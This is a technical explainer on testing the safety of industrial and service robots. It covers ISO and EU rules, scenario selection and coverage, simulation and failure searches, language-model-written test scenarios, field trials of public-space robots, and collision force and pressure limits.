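ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and one for the complete installation. It states the requirements for safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition did, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). According to ANSI, the standard also now divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, sets out how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot,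 adds cybersecurity requirements, and incorporates the rules for collaborative robots, which include the separation formula.

Besides places open to the public, the installation part of the ISO standard excludes hazards from dangerous loads, such as acids, and from the movement of a mobile platform that carries the robot. A growing warehouse could easily introduce these hazards. If it puts the packing arm on a wheeled base, the standard still covers the arm's swing but not the risk that the base runs someone over.

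ISO is developing a standard for walking robots, ISO 25785-1. It applies to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and that "could become unstable in the absence of power". It was a working draft in June 2025, and ISO later listed it as a committee draft, a stage at which experts still comment on the text. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* reported in September 2026 that none of five planned ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots had come out. A new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was awaiting final approval.

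The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home. It also would not apply to a robot if an operator entirely controls its speed and direction of travel. Many humanoids still need remote operators, so the draft may not cover some of the robots companies are deploying now.

In the European Union, manufacturers must meet legal requirements even if no suitable standard exists. The machinery regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may later change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within its defined task and movement space. If its safety functions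 depend on software, the machine must record data about safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for a year.

Machine-learning systems that have such behaviour and perform a safety function get the strictest treatment. An independent body must assess them before sale, whether companies sell them separately as components or build them into a machine, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. A learned controller that only chooses where to grip a bag would not need this assessment if a conventional scanner and safety controller stop the arm, but a camera system that learns to recognise people and triggers the stop might need it.

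The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is uncertain whether the term covers a model that stopped learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training. That reading would bring in most learned safety components. The law's wording gives some support to a narrower reading. Manufacturers must assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour that they can foresee when they put it on the market, which suggests changes that come later. A manufacturer whose person detector no longer learns would still be wise to ask for an independent assessment, since a wrong guess could make the product illegal to sell.

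The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, exempts machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months before these more detailed requirements apply, manufacturers will have to show that a learned safety component is safe under the machinery regulation's general requirements.

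## Choose which scenarios to test

A manufacturer can't show that its person detector is safe by trying it on every person in every warehouse. Its testers have to pick a few hundred situations from a practically endless number, and they will miss any fault that doesn't appear in those situations. They can start from the hazard list, because each rule on it needs at least one scenario in which the robot could break it. But the list doesn't specify how fast the person should walk or what the arm should be holding.

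### From a sentence to a run

Testers start with a sentence such as "a person crosses the aisle while the arm carries a load". *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) calls this a functional scenario. Adding ranges for quantities such as walking speed makes it a logical scenario, and fixing a value within each range makes it a concrete one. Each range can also have a distribution, which describes how often each value occurs. Most adults walk at about 1.4 metres per second, so a tester who draws speeds evenly from 0.5 to 2 will test slow walkers far more often than they occur in the aisle. That does no harm when the aim is to find faults, but it would distort an estimate of how often the arm fails.

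The tester can miss a hazard at each step. If the sentence doesn't mention lighting, nobody will vary it. If the range for walking speed ends at 2 metres per second, no test will include a running child for whom the scanner zone is too small. Some hazards occur only when several values coincide. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that causes trouble only when other obstacles are in particular places.

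### Twenty-five runs out of 15,625

The tester of the packing arm might vary six factors: the person's speed, direction and clothing, the weight of the load, the lighting, and the point in the arm's cycle at which the person appears. With five values for each factor, there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ concrete scenarios. At two minutes per run on the real arm, running them all would take about three weeks, day and night. A seventh factor with five values would increase the time to about 15 weeks.

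Pairwise selection greatly reduces this number. It assumes that most faults need only one or two conditions to occur. The three-second limit that makes the arm drop its load is a fault of this kind, because it needs only a transfer in progress and a person nearby. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, for 375 in all. One run covers 15 of these combinations, so the tester needs at least 25 runs to cover them all.

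Twenty-five are also enough. Number each factor's values from 0 to 4, and let the first two factors, $a$ and $b$, go through all 25 of their combinations. Then set the other four to

$$a+b,\quad a+2b,\quad a+3b,\quad a+4b$$

and keep only the remainder after dividing by five. For $a=2$ and $b=3$, the six values are 2, 3, 0, 3, 1 and 4. Because five is a prime number, the values of any two factors determine $a$ and $b$, so no pair of values can come up twice. The 25 runs therefore contain 375 different pairs, which is all of them.

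The 25 runs are much worse at finding faults that need three conditions. There are 20 ways to choose three factors, and each choice has 125 combinations of values. The runs cover only 500 of these 2,500 combinations. If the arm's camera misses people only when they wear dark clothes in dim light behind a large load, the tester has a four in five chance of missing the fault. Covering every three-factor combination takes at least 125 runs, or about four hours.

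Picking 25 scenarios at random would cover about 64% of the pairs and 18% of the three-factor combinations. The careful design covers many more pairs than random selection does, but hardly any more combinations of three or more factors.

Birkemeyer and Schaefer, in *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, tried pairwise selection on a simulated cruise control that adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Their model of motorway driving allowed 152 trillion concrete scenarios, and 80 were enough to cover every pair of features. To compare sets of scenarios, they made 62 versions of the software, each with one deliberate error, and counted how many each set exposed. The 80 pairwise scenarios exposed more than a set of seven that included each feature once, as expected given that the pairwise set was 11 times as large. Eighty random scenarios typically exposed about as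 many as the pairwise ones, but their results varied more from set to set. A company that will run only one set therefore has some reason to prefer pairwise selection.

The choice of values matters too. Birkemeyer and Schaefer first divided each continuous quantity, such as speed or rainfall, into three classes, assuming the car would behave similarly throughout each class. Random values from the full range then did better than the expert-defined classes. If the packing arm's tester always uses walking speeds of 0.5, 0.9, 1.3, 1.6 and 2 metres per second, they will never find a tracking fault that affects only people walking at 1.0 to 1.2. Drawing a new speed from each fifth of the range for every round of tests makes it possible to find that fault without adding tests.

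Few roboticists seem to select scenarios this way. In their review of 247 papers on robot testing, Chur and colleagues cite one example of combinatorial selection, for driver assistance in cars. They found no paper on boundary-value testing, the old software practice of testing just above and just below every limit.

### Requirements, accidents and logs

Before testers can combine factors, they need situations to take them from. Requirements are the easiest source, since the rules already exist. For example, "Stop before the person comes within reach" leads directly to a scenario in which somebody approaches quickly. Tests like this show whether the robot meets its requirements, but they can't reveal requirements that its makers forgot to include.

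*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) describes an imaginary courier robot that leaves the road to avoid a pile-up and plans to skid to a halt on grass. The grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a group of children. It could have passed a test of every written requirement, because nobody had listed snow as a surface it must handle.

Accident reports contain situations that no requirement mentions. For example, the packing arm's tester can use the case of a driverless forklift that killed a worker in 2015 to write a scenario in which a person clears a jam and then crouches where the sensor can't detect them. Reading such reports takes an afternoon, but few of them give the speeds and distances that a concrete scenario needs, so the tester has to invent them. The reports also describe how earlier machines failed. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022) note in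 *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-based Safety Testing* that car testers have built scenario libraries from police reports and driving data for decades. The libraries worked well for simple functions such as automatic braking, but they are less suitable for highly automated cars, because a situation that is dangerous for human drivers may be easy for the software, and vice versa.

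Logs of normal operation are more realistic than either. If 300 people pass the packing arm each day, its scanner and camera record about 110,000 encounters a year, including some that no tester would think of, such as a man walking backwards while he pulls a trolley. Engineers can replay these recordings in the laboratory after every software update. But someone has to store and label them, and staff may object to being filmed. Rare events may also be missing. One that happens once in 100,000 encounters has a one in three chance of being absent from a year's log. The recorded person also can't react to the robot's new behaviour. If the updated arm swings out earlier than before, the man with the trolley walks straight into it in the replay, when in reality he might have stopped.

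### Measure the range of situations

Alexander and colleagues propose situation coverage to check whether scenarios from all these sources are varied enough. The tester lists the elements that can make up a situation, such as terrain, weather, other vehicles and the robot's task, and records which elements and combinations the tests have included. Writing the list may remind the tester of conditions they had overlooked, such as snow. The tester is also less likely to repeat the programmer's mistakes, because they work from the robot's surroundings rather than its software.

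Alexander and colleagues distinguish two ways of counting which situations have been covered. In the macro form, the tester looks at the set-up, so a trolley parked in the packing arm's aisle counts as covered. In the micro form, the tester watches the run and counts the trolley only if it interacts with the arm, for example if a worker pushes it under a moving load. The macro form is much easier to automate, but a tester can reach high coverage with easy tests in which each element appears once and causes no difficulty. Both forms rely on the assumption that the robot behaves alike in all the situations the tester has grouped together. Alexander and colleagues want a reason for believing this, such as experience with similar robots, and they don't recommend relying on coverage alone.

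Lesage and Alexander applied the idea to their simulated welding cell, with the safety cage removed. They ran 6,000 configurations in batches of 1,000, varying the positions of the arm and operator and whether the arm's speed was restricted. Each batch took about five hours on a laptop, or 18 seconds per run. As their measure, they took pairs of conditions, such as "the arm is moving" and "the operator is in the cell", and counted how many of the four true-or-false combinations had occurred in the runs.

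All six batches scored between 54% and 55%. Part of the shortfall can't be closed because the list includes impossible combinations, such as the operator standing at the bench and at the welder at once. Until someone removes these combinations, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from missing tests.

The runs were more useful than the score. In some of them, the operator collided with an arm that wasn't moving. The hazard analysis listed no unsafe command that could explain this, because it covered commands and the operator doesn't receive any. Lesage and Alexander also found that the arm could reach outside its cell and hit someone there. They had grouped the runs by the hazards and unsafe commands involved and looked at examples from each group, so they didn't have to read 6,000 logs to find this. However, the operator stood still throughout every run, so the study didn't test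 what happens when a person walks into the arm's path, regardless of its coverage score.

### Search for failures

The software chose five of those six batches using the results of earlier runs, rather than at random, which is the basic idea of a failure search. On the packing arm, a search might begin with 20 random scenarios and score each by how close the arm came to the person. It would keep the five scenarios where the arm came closest, change some of their speeds and loads to make 20 new scenarios, and repeat. Chur and colleagues describe several such systems, including one that searches for unexpected human actions that would make a robot dangerous.

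In the welding cell, the guided batches covered no more than the random one and triggered the same hazards, probably because failures were so common that random runs found them easily. In five of the six batches, every configuration tested produced a hazard, an unsafe command or both. A guided search should help more when failures are rare. If one configuration in 10,000 failed, random runs at 18 seconds each would take about 50 hours on average to find one. A guided search could be much quicker if configurations that nearly fail are similar to those that do.

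Weng and colleagues simulated an automated car behind another vehicle and varied how that vehicle drove. When the vehicle ahead kept its speed and lane, the automated car crashed in 3.9% of 1,000 runs. The crash rate rose to 16.4% when the other vehicle cut in and braked, a manoeuvre based on published test standards. It reached 40.7% when the other vehicle was controlled by a neural network that had learned by trial and error to cause crashes.

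The standard manoeuvre is still worth testing alongside the network because it exposes failures that the network misses. From about 7% of the starting situations, the automated car was safe against the network but unsafe against the standard manoeuvre, while the opposite was true for about 32%. In one case from the 7%, the network cut in and braked too early, which left the automated car time to stop, whereas the standard manoeuvre waited and caused a collision. A search can settle on one kind of attack that works and neglect the rest, so the rate of failures it finds is a poor measure of how much it has explored.

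### Scenarios written by language models

A search over speeds and loads won't produce a scenario in which a worker kneels to tie a shoelace unless someone has included kneeling as an option. Several groups now use language models to write scenarios because the models can generate cases like this.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, tested a wheeled robot from PAL Robotics in a simulated warehouse with two simulated people. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model now well over a year old, a labeled map, the robot's route and a requirement such as keeping a safe distance. The model described what the people were doing and chose the points they would walk through. After each simulation, the model received the results and revised the people's movements, up to four times per scenario. They compared this with the same model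 working without feedback or any memory of earlier scenarios.

With feedback on the distance requirement, the average number of collisions the robot caused rose on all five routes, from 0.7 to 8.0 on one but only from 1.2 to 1.3 on another. The written descriptions also became more varied, but the actual movements of the robot and the people became less varied on every route. Someone who judged the tests by reading them would therefore have overestimated how varied they were. Wu and colleagues also recommend labeling the map by hand and checking the model's description of the warehouse.

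Hodge and colleagues used two small language models that run on a laptop, one to write scenarios and one to criticise them. The robot was a simulated vehicle with a learned controller. It had to visit numbered tiles around the edge of a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles. The language models wrote 512 layouts, two random generators produced 512 each, and the robot attempted every layout 50 times. It succeeded in 82% and 80% of runs on the two random sets, and less often on the language models' layouts.

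This comparison favors the language models because they mostly chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum allowed. Both random generators used between one and 20 tiles, and one placed one to ten obstacles while the other placed five to ten. A random generator with both numbers set to the maximum would also have produced harder layouts and would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the models' layouts contained more than ten obstacles, against explicit instructions, so a failure in those layouts is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in its intended use.

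The models arranged obstacles in arcs, walls and T-junctions, which random placement seldom produces, and described each layout. In one of the worst layouts, a dense cluster near the starting point led to 144 collisions in 50 runs. The descriptions helped Hodge and colleagues group the failures, and they found that the robot had trouble when it had to reverse, because it had no rear-facing sensor. The random layouts covered the floor more evenly, and one also happened to cause a severe failure. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both kinds of layout.

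### Known, unknown, safe and unsafe

All these methods raise the question of when the tester has done enough. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles from 2022, deals with harm that a vehicle causes although nothing in it has broken, because it can't cope with some situation. It sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. The same four groups work for the packing arm:

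| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult walks up and the arm stops in time | A child runs up and the arm stops too late |
| Unknown | A balloon drifts over the belt and the arm carries on harmlessly | Low sun through a new skylight hides a person from the camera |

Nobody can fill in the bottom row in advance, because writing a situation down makes it known. The two entries there are examples of what a tester would add after finding such a situation. Hodge and colleagues explain that, under the standard, verification checks the known situations and validation looks for unknown ones that are unsafe. When the tester finds one, it moves to the known unsafe group. If engineers then fix the robot and it passes a new test, the situation becomes known and safe. The standard doesn't say how to choose scenarios for these tests, which Birkemeyer and Schaefer think makes it hard to apply.

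It is tempting to use a coverage figure to show that the unknown part has become small. But coverage is a fraction. If $L$ is the set of situations on the tester's list and $T$ is the set of situations tested, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|L|}$$

and an unknown situation is, by definition, not in $L$. It affects neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction.

The 25 runs on the packing arm cover 100% of the pairs on the list. Then someone reads about the death at the Korean pepper plant, where the man was holding a box, and adds a seventh factor with five values for what the person is carrying. The person's hands were empty in all 25 runs, so the runs cover only 405 of the 525 pairs now on the list, and coverage falls to 77%. The arm is as safe as it was before, and the tester knows more about it. A team that wants a high coverage figure therefore has a reason to leave out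 factors like this one.

Hodge and colleagues accept that their method has no absolute measure of coverage, because its purpose is to find situations that nobody has listed. It is more informative to record how often new tests, logs or reviewers still turn up a situation that wasn't on the list. If the last 500 hours of logs added nothing, that is some evidence that the list is nearly complete for this warehouse in this season.

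### Does it matter which test comes first?

A tester with a limited budget wants to find failures early. Weng and colleagues proved that starting with the most dangerous-looking scenarios doesn't help if the tester knows nothing about the robot.

Their theorem compares two testing methods that use the same scenarios, the same way of scoring a run and the same rule for when to stop. Neither repeats a run, and they differ only in the order in which they pick scenarios or the probability of picking each one. "Knows nothing" has an exact meaning here: every conceivable way in which the robot and its surroundings could respond is equally likely. Let $f$ be one of these ways, $g_m$ a particular sequence of $m$ results, such as "pass, pass, fail", and $A_1$ and $A_2$ the two methods. Then

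$$\sum_{f} P(g_m \mid f, m, A_1) = \sum_{f} P(g_m \mid f, m, A_2)$$

Averaged over all possible robots, both methods are equally likely to produce any given sequence of results. It follows that neither finds failures sooner.

Three scenarios are enough to see why. A person walks, jogs or runs towards the arm, and the arm either passes (P) or fails (F) each test. This gives eight possible robots, one for each combination of results. The last two columns show how many tests it takes to find the first failure.

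| Robot | Walk | Jog | Run | Starting with walk | Starting with run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P | P | none | none |
| 2 | P | P | F | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | P | F | P | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | P | F | F | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | F | P | P | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | F | P | F | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | F | F | P | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | F | F | F | 1 | 1 |

Both columns add up to 11 tests, an average of about 1.6 for each of the seven faulty robots. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either. If the arm passes the running test, four robots remain possible. Two of them fail the jogging test and two fail the walking test, so the result doesn't help the tester choose what to try next. The general proof applies the same fact to each run in turn.

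Few engineers would consider robot 5 realistic, since it stops in time for a runner and a jogger but hits someone who is walking. If we assume an arm that can stop for a faster person can also stop for a slower one, only robots 1, 2, 4 and 8 are left. Starting with the runner finds every faulty robot among these four on the first test, while starting with the walker takes two tests on average.

Weng and colleagues themselves give the main reply to the theorem, which is that real robots obey physics and their makers know a lot about them, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Researchers can show that a search finds crashes quickly in one particular driving program without contradicting the theorem, because they are not considering every conceivable program.

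The remaining danger is that this knowledge is wrong for the robot being tested. Weng and colleagues simulated Cassie, a two-legged robot, with two different walking controllers and pushed it from various directions. Starting with pushes from behind found failures sooner with one controller, while starting with pushes from the front found them sooner with the other. Starting with the hardest pushes wasn't reliable either, because in one condition the robot with the first controller stayed upright under a sideways push of 20 newtons but fell under one of 10.

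Scenarios are easier to choose for a fixed program because the tester can read the code. Anyone who reads the packing arm's code will find the three-second limit and can test transfers of 2.9 and 3.1 seconds. With a learned controller, the tester has to rely on experience, which may not carry over from one model to the next. In the LIBERO-Plus tests, ΔWAM handled unusual starting positions well but failed when the camera moved, so a tester who had learned from OpenVLA-OFT to begin with unusual starting positions would have found little wrong with it.

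It therefore makes sense to base only some of the test runs on a hunch. Suppose a fault shows up in one of every 500 scenarios and the tester can do 1,000 runs. If all the runs are random, the chance of finding the fault is about 86%, but if they all follow a hunch that turns out to be wrong, it could be zero. With 500 of each, the chance is still 63% when the hunch is wrong. If the hunch makes each directed run ten times as likely to hit the fault, the tester is almost certain to find it. The random runs can also help estimate how often the robot will fail in service, which requires runs that nobody has steered towards failure.

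## Run the tests in simulation and on the physical robot

Testers usually repeat each scenario, because the same set-up can end differently from one run to the next. On the real packing arm, running the 25 pairwise scenarios once takes 50 minutes. Running each one 20 times takes almost 17 hours, and doing the same for the 125 scenarios that cover every three-factor combination would take about three and a half days. Many of the scenarios also need something to stand in for a person walking towards a moving arm. Testers therefore run most scenarios in simulation and save the physical robot for what is hard to simulate accurately, such as how hard the arm hits.

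### A hundred thousand runs in seven hours

Pasch and colleagues tried their RoboVAST software on a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot. The robot navigated with Nav2, a standard open-source package with hand-written rules, so they were testing a programmed controller.

To build each scenario, RoboVAST generates or loads a floor plan, picks a route that the robot can complete, and places obstacles along it. It records the starting number for every random choice so that anyone can rebuild the same scenario. If the obstacles don't fit in the room, it discards the scenario and doesn't count it as a robot failure.

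Nav2's developers test it on a single map. Pasch and colleagues used five, including one based on a real university building and two designed to make navigation difficult with corridors and nested rooms. They created 5,480 configurations (concrete scenarios, each with fixed robot settings) and planned 20 runs of each. The simulated robot covered 1,873 kilometres in about 1,800 simulated hours. A single physical robot would have had to run nonstop for 75 days, but a cluster with 1,920 processors finished the simulations in about seven hours.

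The configurations formed three sets. In the performance set, the robot drove along routes with no added obstacles, and the software measured how far it strayed from the ideal path. In the robustness set, the software added noise to the robot's laser readings or deleted some of them. In the safety set, the software put 80-centimetre cubes on or near the route, or made a 50-centimetre cube appear 1 or 2 metres in front of the robot.

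| Set | Configurations | Runs passed | Runs failed | Share of failures in configurations that failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,816 | 31,714 | 609 | 35% |
| Robustness | 1,792 | 26,041 | 5,409 | 33% |
| Safety | 1,872 | 15,901 | 10,065 | 94% |

The safety set should have produced 37,440 results, but the table has only 25,966. Pasch and colleagues left out runs in which the robot failed to start because they considered these failures unrelated to navigation. If that explains the whole gap, 31% of the runs in the safety set failed to start, compared with 11% or 12% in the other two sets. The obstacles may therefore have contributed to these failures, perhaps because some cubes appeared too close to the robot's starting point. The reported pass rate is 61%. It would be 42% if every missing run had failed, and 73% if every one had passed.

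### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

In the safety set, 9,463 of the 10,065 failures came from configurations in which the robot failed every run. At 20 runs each, that is at least 474 configurations, about a quarter of the set. In the rest, only 3.6% of runs failed. Pasch and colleagues found that the repeated failures occurred when there were many obstacles or when a cube suddenly appeared.

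These are systematic failures, the easier kind to repair. An engineer can rebuild the scenario, remove one cube and see whether the robot now passes. If it does, the engineer can put the cube back and change the robot's settings instead. A single run of each configuration would have exposed nearly all of these failures.

In the robustness set, by contrast, two-thirds of the failures came from configurations that the robot sometimes passed. Pasch and colleagues attribute this to the random noise and to the long routes, which gave small errors time to build up. Excluding the configurations that always failed, 12% of runs failed. A tester who ran each of the remaining configurations once would have seen most of them pass and might have assumed they were safe.

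Twenty repetitions are enough to distinguish a configuration that nearly always fails from one that nearly always passes, but they often miss rare faults. A robot that fails once in 100 runs on average has an 82% chance of passing all 20.

The robot mostly failed at corners, in doorways and near walls, and rarely in open areas or straight corridors. Many successful routes went through places with few failures, so the pattern doesn't just reflect where the robot drove most. The tester can use this pattern to choose the next scenarios. But they may have to rerun a scenario to find out why the robot failed in a particular doorway, because Pasch and colleagues didn't store the laser scans or camera images, to save space.

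### A failure without a collision

Pasch and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the robot ever came closer to an obstacle than a minimum distance, which they calculated from three lengths. A failed run in the safety set therefore doesn't necessarily mean the robot hit anything.

The last of these is the stopping distance. At its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs

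$$s = \frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{0.5^2}{2 \times 2.5} = 0.05\ \text{m}$$

to stop. The robot's radius is 0.15 metres. For the radius of a cube, they took the distance from its centre to a corner, which for an 80-centimetre cube seen from above is 0.57 metres. Measured from centre to centre, the minimum distance is therefore

$$d_{\min} = 0.57 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.77\ \text{m}$$

This treats the cube as a cylinder that just encloses it. The robot has to leave a gap of 5 centimetres at a corner. The middle of a flat side is only 0.40 metres from the cube's centre, so the robot has to leave 0.77 − 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.22 metres there. If it passes the middle of a flat side with a gap of 20 centimetres, the run counts as a safety failure.

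The robot's default settings make such failures likely. Nav2 treats the robot as a disc with a radius of 22 centimetres, so it may plan a path that brings the robot's centre as close as 22 centimetres to a flat side. The pass/fail rule requires at least 37 centimetres. Suppose a cube stands in the middle of a corridor 1.6 metres wide, leaving 40 centimetres on either side. The robot is 30 centimetres wide, so it fits. But every run in which it gets past the cube will fail, because the corridor would have to be at least 1.83 metres wide for the robot's centre to stay 37 centimetres from the cube. This conflict between the rule and the planner would also produce failures that recur in every run. The published totals don't separate collisions from close passes, so some of the 94% may be close passes.

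The rule is too lax in other respects. The 5 centimetres allow for braking but not for the robot's reaction time, and a delay of 0.1 seconds would add another 5 centimetres to the stopping distance. The rule also assumes that the obstacle stands still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 32 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds the robot needs to brake.

For obstacles that don't move, a better rule would measure the gap $g$ between the two surfaces and make the required gap depend on the robot's speed towards the obstacle. If $t_r$ is the reaction time, the robot passes as long as

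$$g \ge v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

at every moment. At full speed with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, that is 10 centimetres. The tester can try both rules on a few invented recordings before using either. In this comparison, to be cautious, the second rule uses the robot's full speed whichever way it is heading.

| Recording | Minimum distance between centres | Gap that depends on speed |
|---|---|---|
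| Passes a flat side at full speed, 20 cm away | Fail | Pass |
| Passes a corner at full speed, 6 cm away | Pass | Fail |
| Brakes in time, then waits 10 cm from a flat side | Fail | Pass |
| Drives into a flat side | Fail | Fail |

The two rules give the same result only for the collision. It makes sense to record contact, the smallest gap and the speed at that gap separately, so the tester can correct the rule later without repeating 100,000 runs.

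A rule that is too strict can make serious failures harder to find. If only 1% of the 10,065 failures were collisions, an engineer who opened the recordings at random would look at about 100 before finding one. To satisfy the rule, the engineer may also make the robot so cautious that it keeps getting stuck and staff have to go near it to free it.

The performance set has the opposite mistake. It allowed an average deviation from the ideal path equal to the path's length multiplied by the robot's radius. With a radius of about 0.2 metres, a robot on a 30-metre route could stray by 6 metres on average and still pass, so the 98% pass rate is weak evidence that the robot followed its path well. The formula also multiplies two lengths, which gives an area rather than a distance, so the limit depends on the units used. The same calculation in centimetres would give a limit of 600 metres.

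A run in the robustness set failed if the errors in the robot's estimate of its own position added up to more than 30 centimetres over the whole run. If the estimate were always 1 centimetre off and the software added that error to the total every second, the robot would fail after about half a minute. Driving the same route twice would roughly double the total. A limit on the largest error at any one moment would show more directly whether the robot got lost.

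### Stand-ins for a child and a grill

RoboVAST's simulated laser errors were random, so they tend to average out over many readings. Real sensors also make errors that don't average out. For example, a camera may miss a shiny pole every time, and a tester won't find that problem in simulation unless the simulator includes it.

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) tested three robots for public spaces in Germany between 2023 and 2025. An Angsa robot picks up cigarette butts and bottle caps in parks, an Adlatus robot sweeps a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station, and a Pepper humanoid recommends books in a library. The Pepper stayed attached to its charging station throughout, so the safety tests concentrated on the other two.

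To check whether a robot detects people, testers use test pieces, which are simple shapes with a known size and surface. For laser scanners, these are usually cylinders and cones covered in black, white or reflective material. The black material reflects only 1.8% of the light, about as much as black corduroy trousers. But Memmesheimer and colleagues point out that industrial standards mostly assume healthy working adults who know about the robot, which doesn't describe the people in a park.

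They therefore made new test pieces for the park robot. They represented a standing five-year-old with a cylinder on a tapering base, 1 metre tall in total and 12 centimetres across at its widest, and a squatting child with a cylinder 50 centimetres high and 30 wide. They covered these in denim or in molleton, a cloth that reflects little light. A 2-centimetre pipe represented a hiking pole, whose owner could fall if the robot drove into it. A chrome pipe 1.1 centimetres thick represented the leg of a charcoal grill. The shapes are round, so their orientation doesn't matter, and other laboratories can easily copy them.

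In November 2024 the robot drove towards these objects on artificial grass in Stuttgart. Its camera detected them in most cases but missed the grill leg. Even safety laser scanners have trouble with thin, shiny objects like this one. A robot that bumps into a grill could scatter hot embers over people it never touches, so a test that counted only contact with people would miss this danger.

The successful detections are also only limited evidence that the robot is safe. The robot's only safety function for detecting people was its bumper, which works by contact. The camera helped the robot avoid people, but nobody had rated its reliability. Even if the camera detects the child in all 20 tests, the robot still depends on the bumper when the camera fails, so the tester has to find out how hard the bumper hits.

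### Stops, stairs and sudden turns

Both cleaning robots stopped immediately when someone pressed the emergency button, so they passed. Filming the stop also lets a tester measure the stopping time and distance, which the scanner zones depend on. Testers should film the packing arm carrying its heaviest load at full speed, when it takes longest to stop.

The underpass robot, which had a certified laser scanner at the front, stopped in time for a black cylinder in a test based on the standard for commercial floor-cleaning machines. It also stopped at the top of a flight of stairs, where a heavy sweeper that drove over the edge could land on someone below. Memmesheimer and colleagues didn't calculate how reliable the robot's safety functions were, so these tests show that the scanner and the stopping function worked on that day, but not how often they will break down.

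Panel members judging how well the park robot dealt with people noticed a hazard outside the safety tests. The robot sometimes turned so quickly and sharply that anyone nearby had to get out of the way. Driving it only straight at test pieces would not have revealed this. For the underpass robot, turning was a concern from the beginning. It drives about 2 metres from a wall and turns on the spot at the end of its path, which leaves a passage about 60 centimetres wide for anyone between the robot and the wall.

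The panel didn't repeat the safety tests when the robots moved to public places in 2025, because it judged that the robots hadn't changed. This judgment is hard to check, since the robots were under continuous development and nobody systematically recorded their software versions. The surroundings had also changed. Wet grass can lengthen a robot's stopping distance and low sun can blind its camera, even if its software is the same.

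### How hard a robot may hit someone

The safety experts drove the park robot into measuring devices at 0.3 metres per second, its target speed when it works by itself. In remote-controlled mode, the robot moved faster and its impact force exceeded the acceptable level. Memmesheimer and colleagues don't report the speed or force for that mode, but the same robot generally hits harder when it moves faster.

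Suppose a robot with effective mass $m$ hits a body part that behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$ and can't move away. The spring is compressed by a distance $x$ until it has absorbed all the robot's kinetic energy, so $\tfrac12 mv^2 = \tfrac12 kx^2$. The peak force is $kx$, which gives

$$F = v\sqrt{mk}$$

Doubling the speed doubles the peak force. The packing arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. If it hits a fairly stiff body part that needs 60 newtons for each millimetre of compression, the peak force is about 190 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and about 775 newtons at 1 metre per second. If the limit for that body part were 200 newtons, the arm would pass in manual mode and fail by a wide margin in normal operation.

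A person with a remote control can be more dangerous than the software, especially when unloading the robot in a crowded park, so a tester has to measure the force in every mode in which the robot can move near people. The surest remedy is a speed limit in the safety function that applies whether a person or the software is steering.

The force also depends on what the robot hits. With a softer body part, which takes only 15 newtons to compress by a millimetre, the peak force at 0.25 metres per second falls to about 97 newtons, but the robot presses in about twice as far. The German experts therefore used four devices with different stiffnesses. Drives & Controls' *Kit ensures that human-robot interactions are safe* describes a measuring kit from the safety company Pilz that has nine springs to represent different parts of the body and films that record pressure.

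Pressure needs its own limit because a small contact area concentrates the force. If the packing arm presses with 100 newtons through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, the average pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. If it presses with the same force through a metal edge of half a square centimetre, the pressure is 20 times as high. DGUV requires testers to measure both the highest force and the highest local pressure.

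They also have to measure two kinds of contact. If the packing arm hits a hand in mid-air, the hand moves away and absorbs only part of the energy. For a hand and forearm of 2 kilograms, the force in the example falls from 190 newtons to about 80. If the hand is lying on the carton stand, it can't move away, and the motors may keep pressing on it after the impact. The European COVR project wrote separate instructions for the two cases in *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* (2021) and *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object*.

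The arm should carry its real gripper and load during these tests, because an arm that passes with a soft bag might fail with a sharp-cornered box. The Danish Technological Institute's *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots* describes testing the robot, tool and workpiece together.

ISO (2023) standardised how to take and analyse these measurements for professional use in industry and services. The document doesn't cover falls or injuries from friction or shearing. It also doesn't explain how to find the places where contact could happen, so if the hazard list doesn't include the possibility that someone might rest a hand on the carton stand, nobody will put a measuring device there.

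### Where the limits come from

The limits come from ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which gives values for 29 places on the body. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that unintended contact must not go beyond the point where pain begins, and that even slight injuries are unacceptable.

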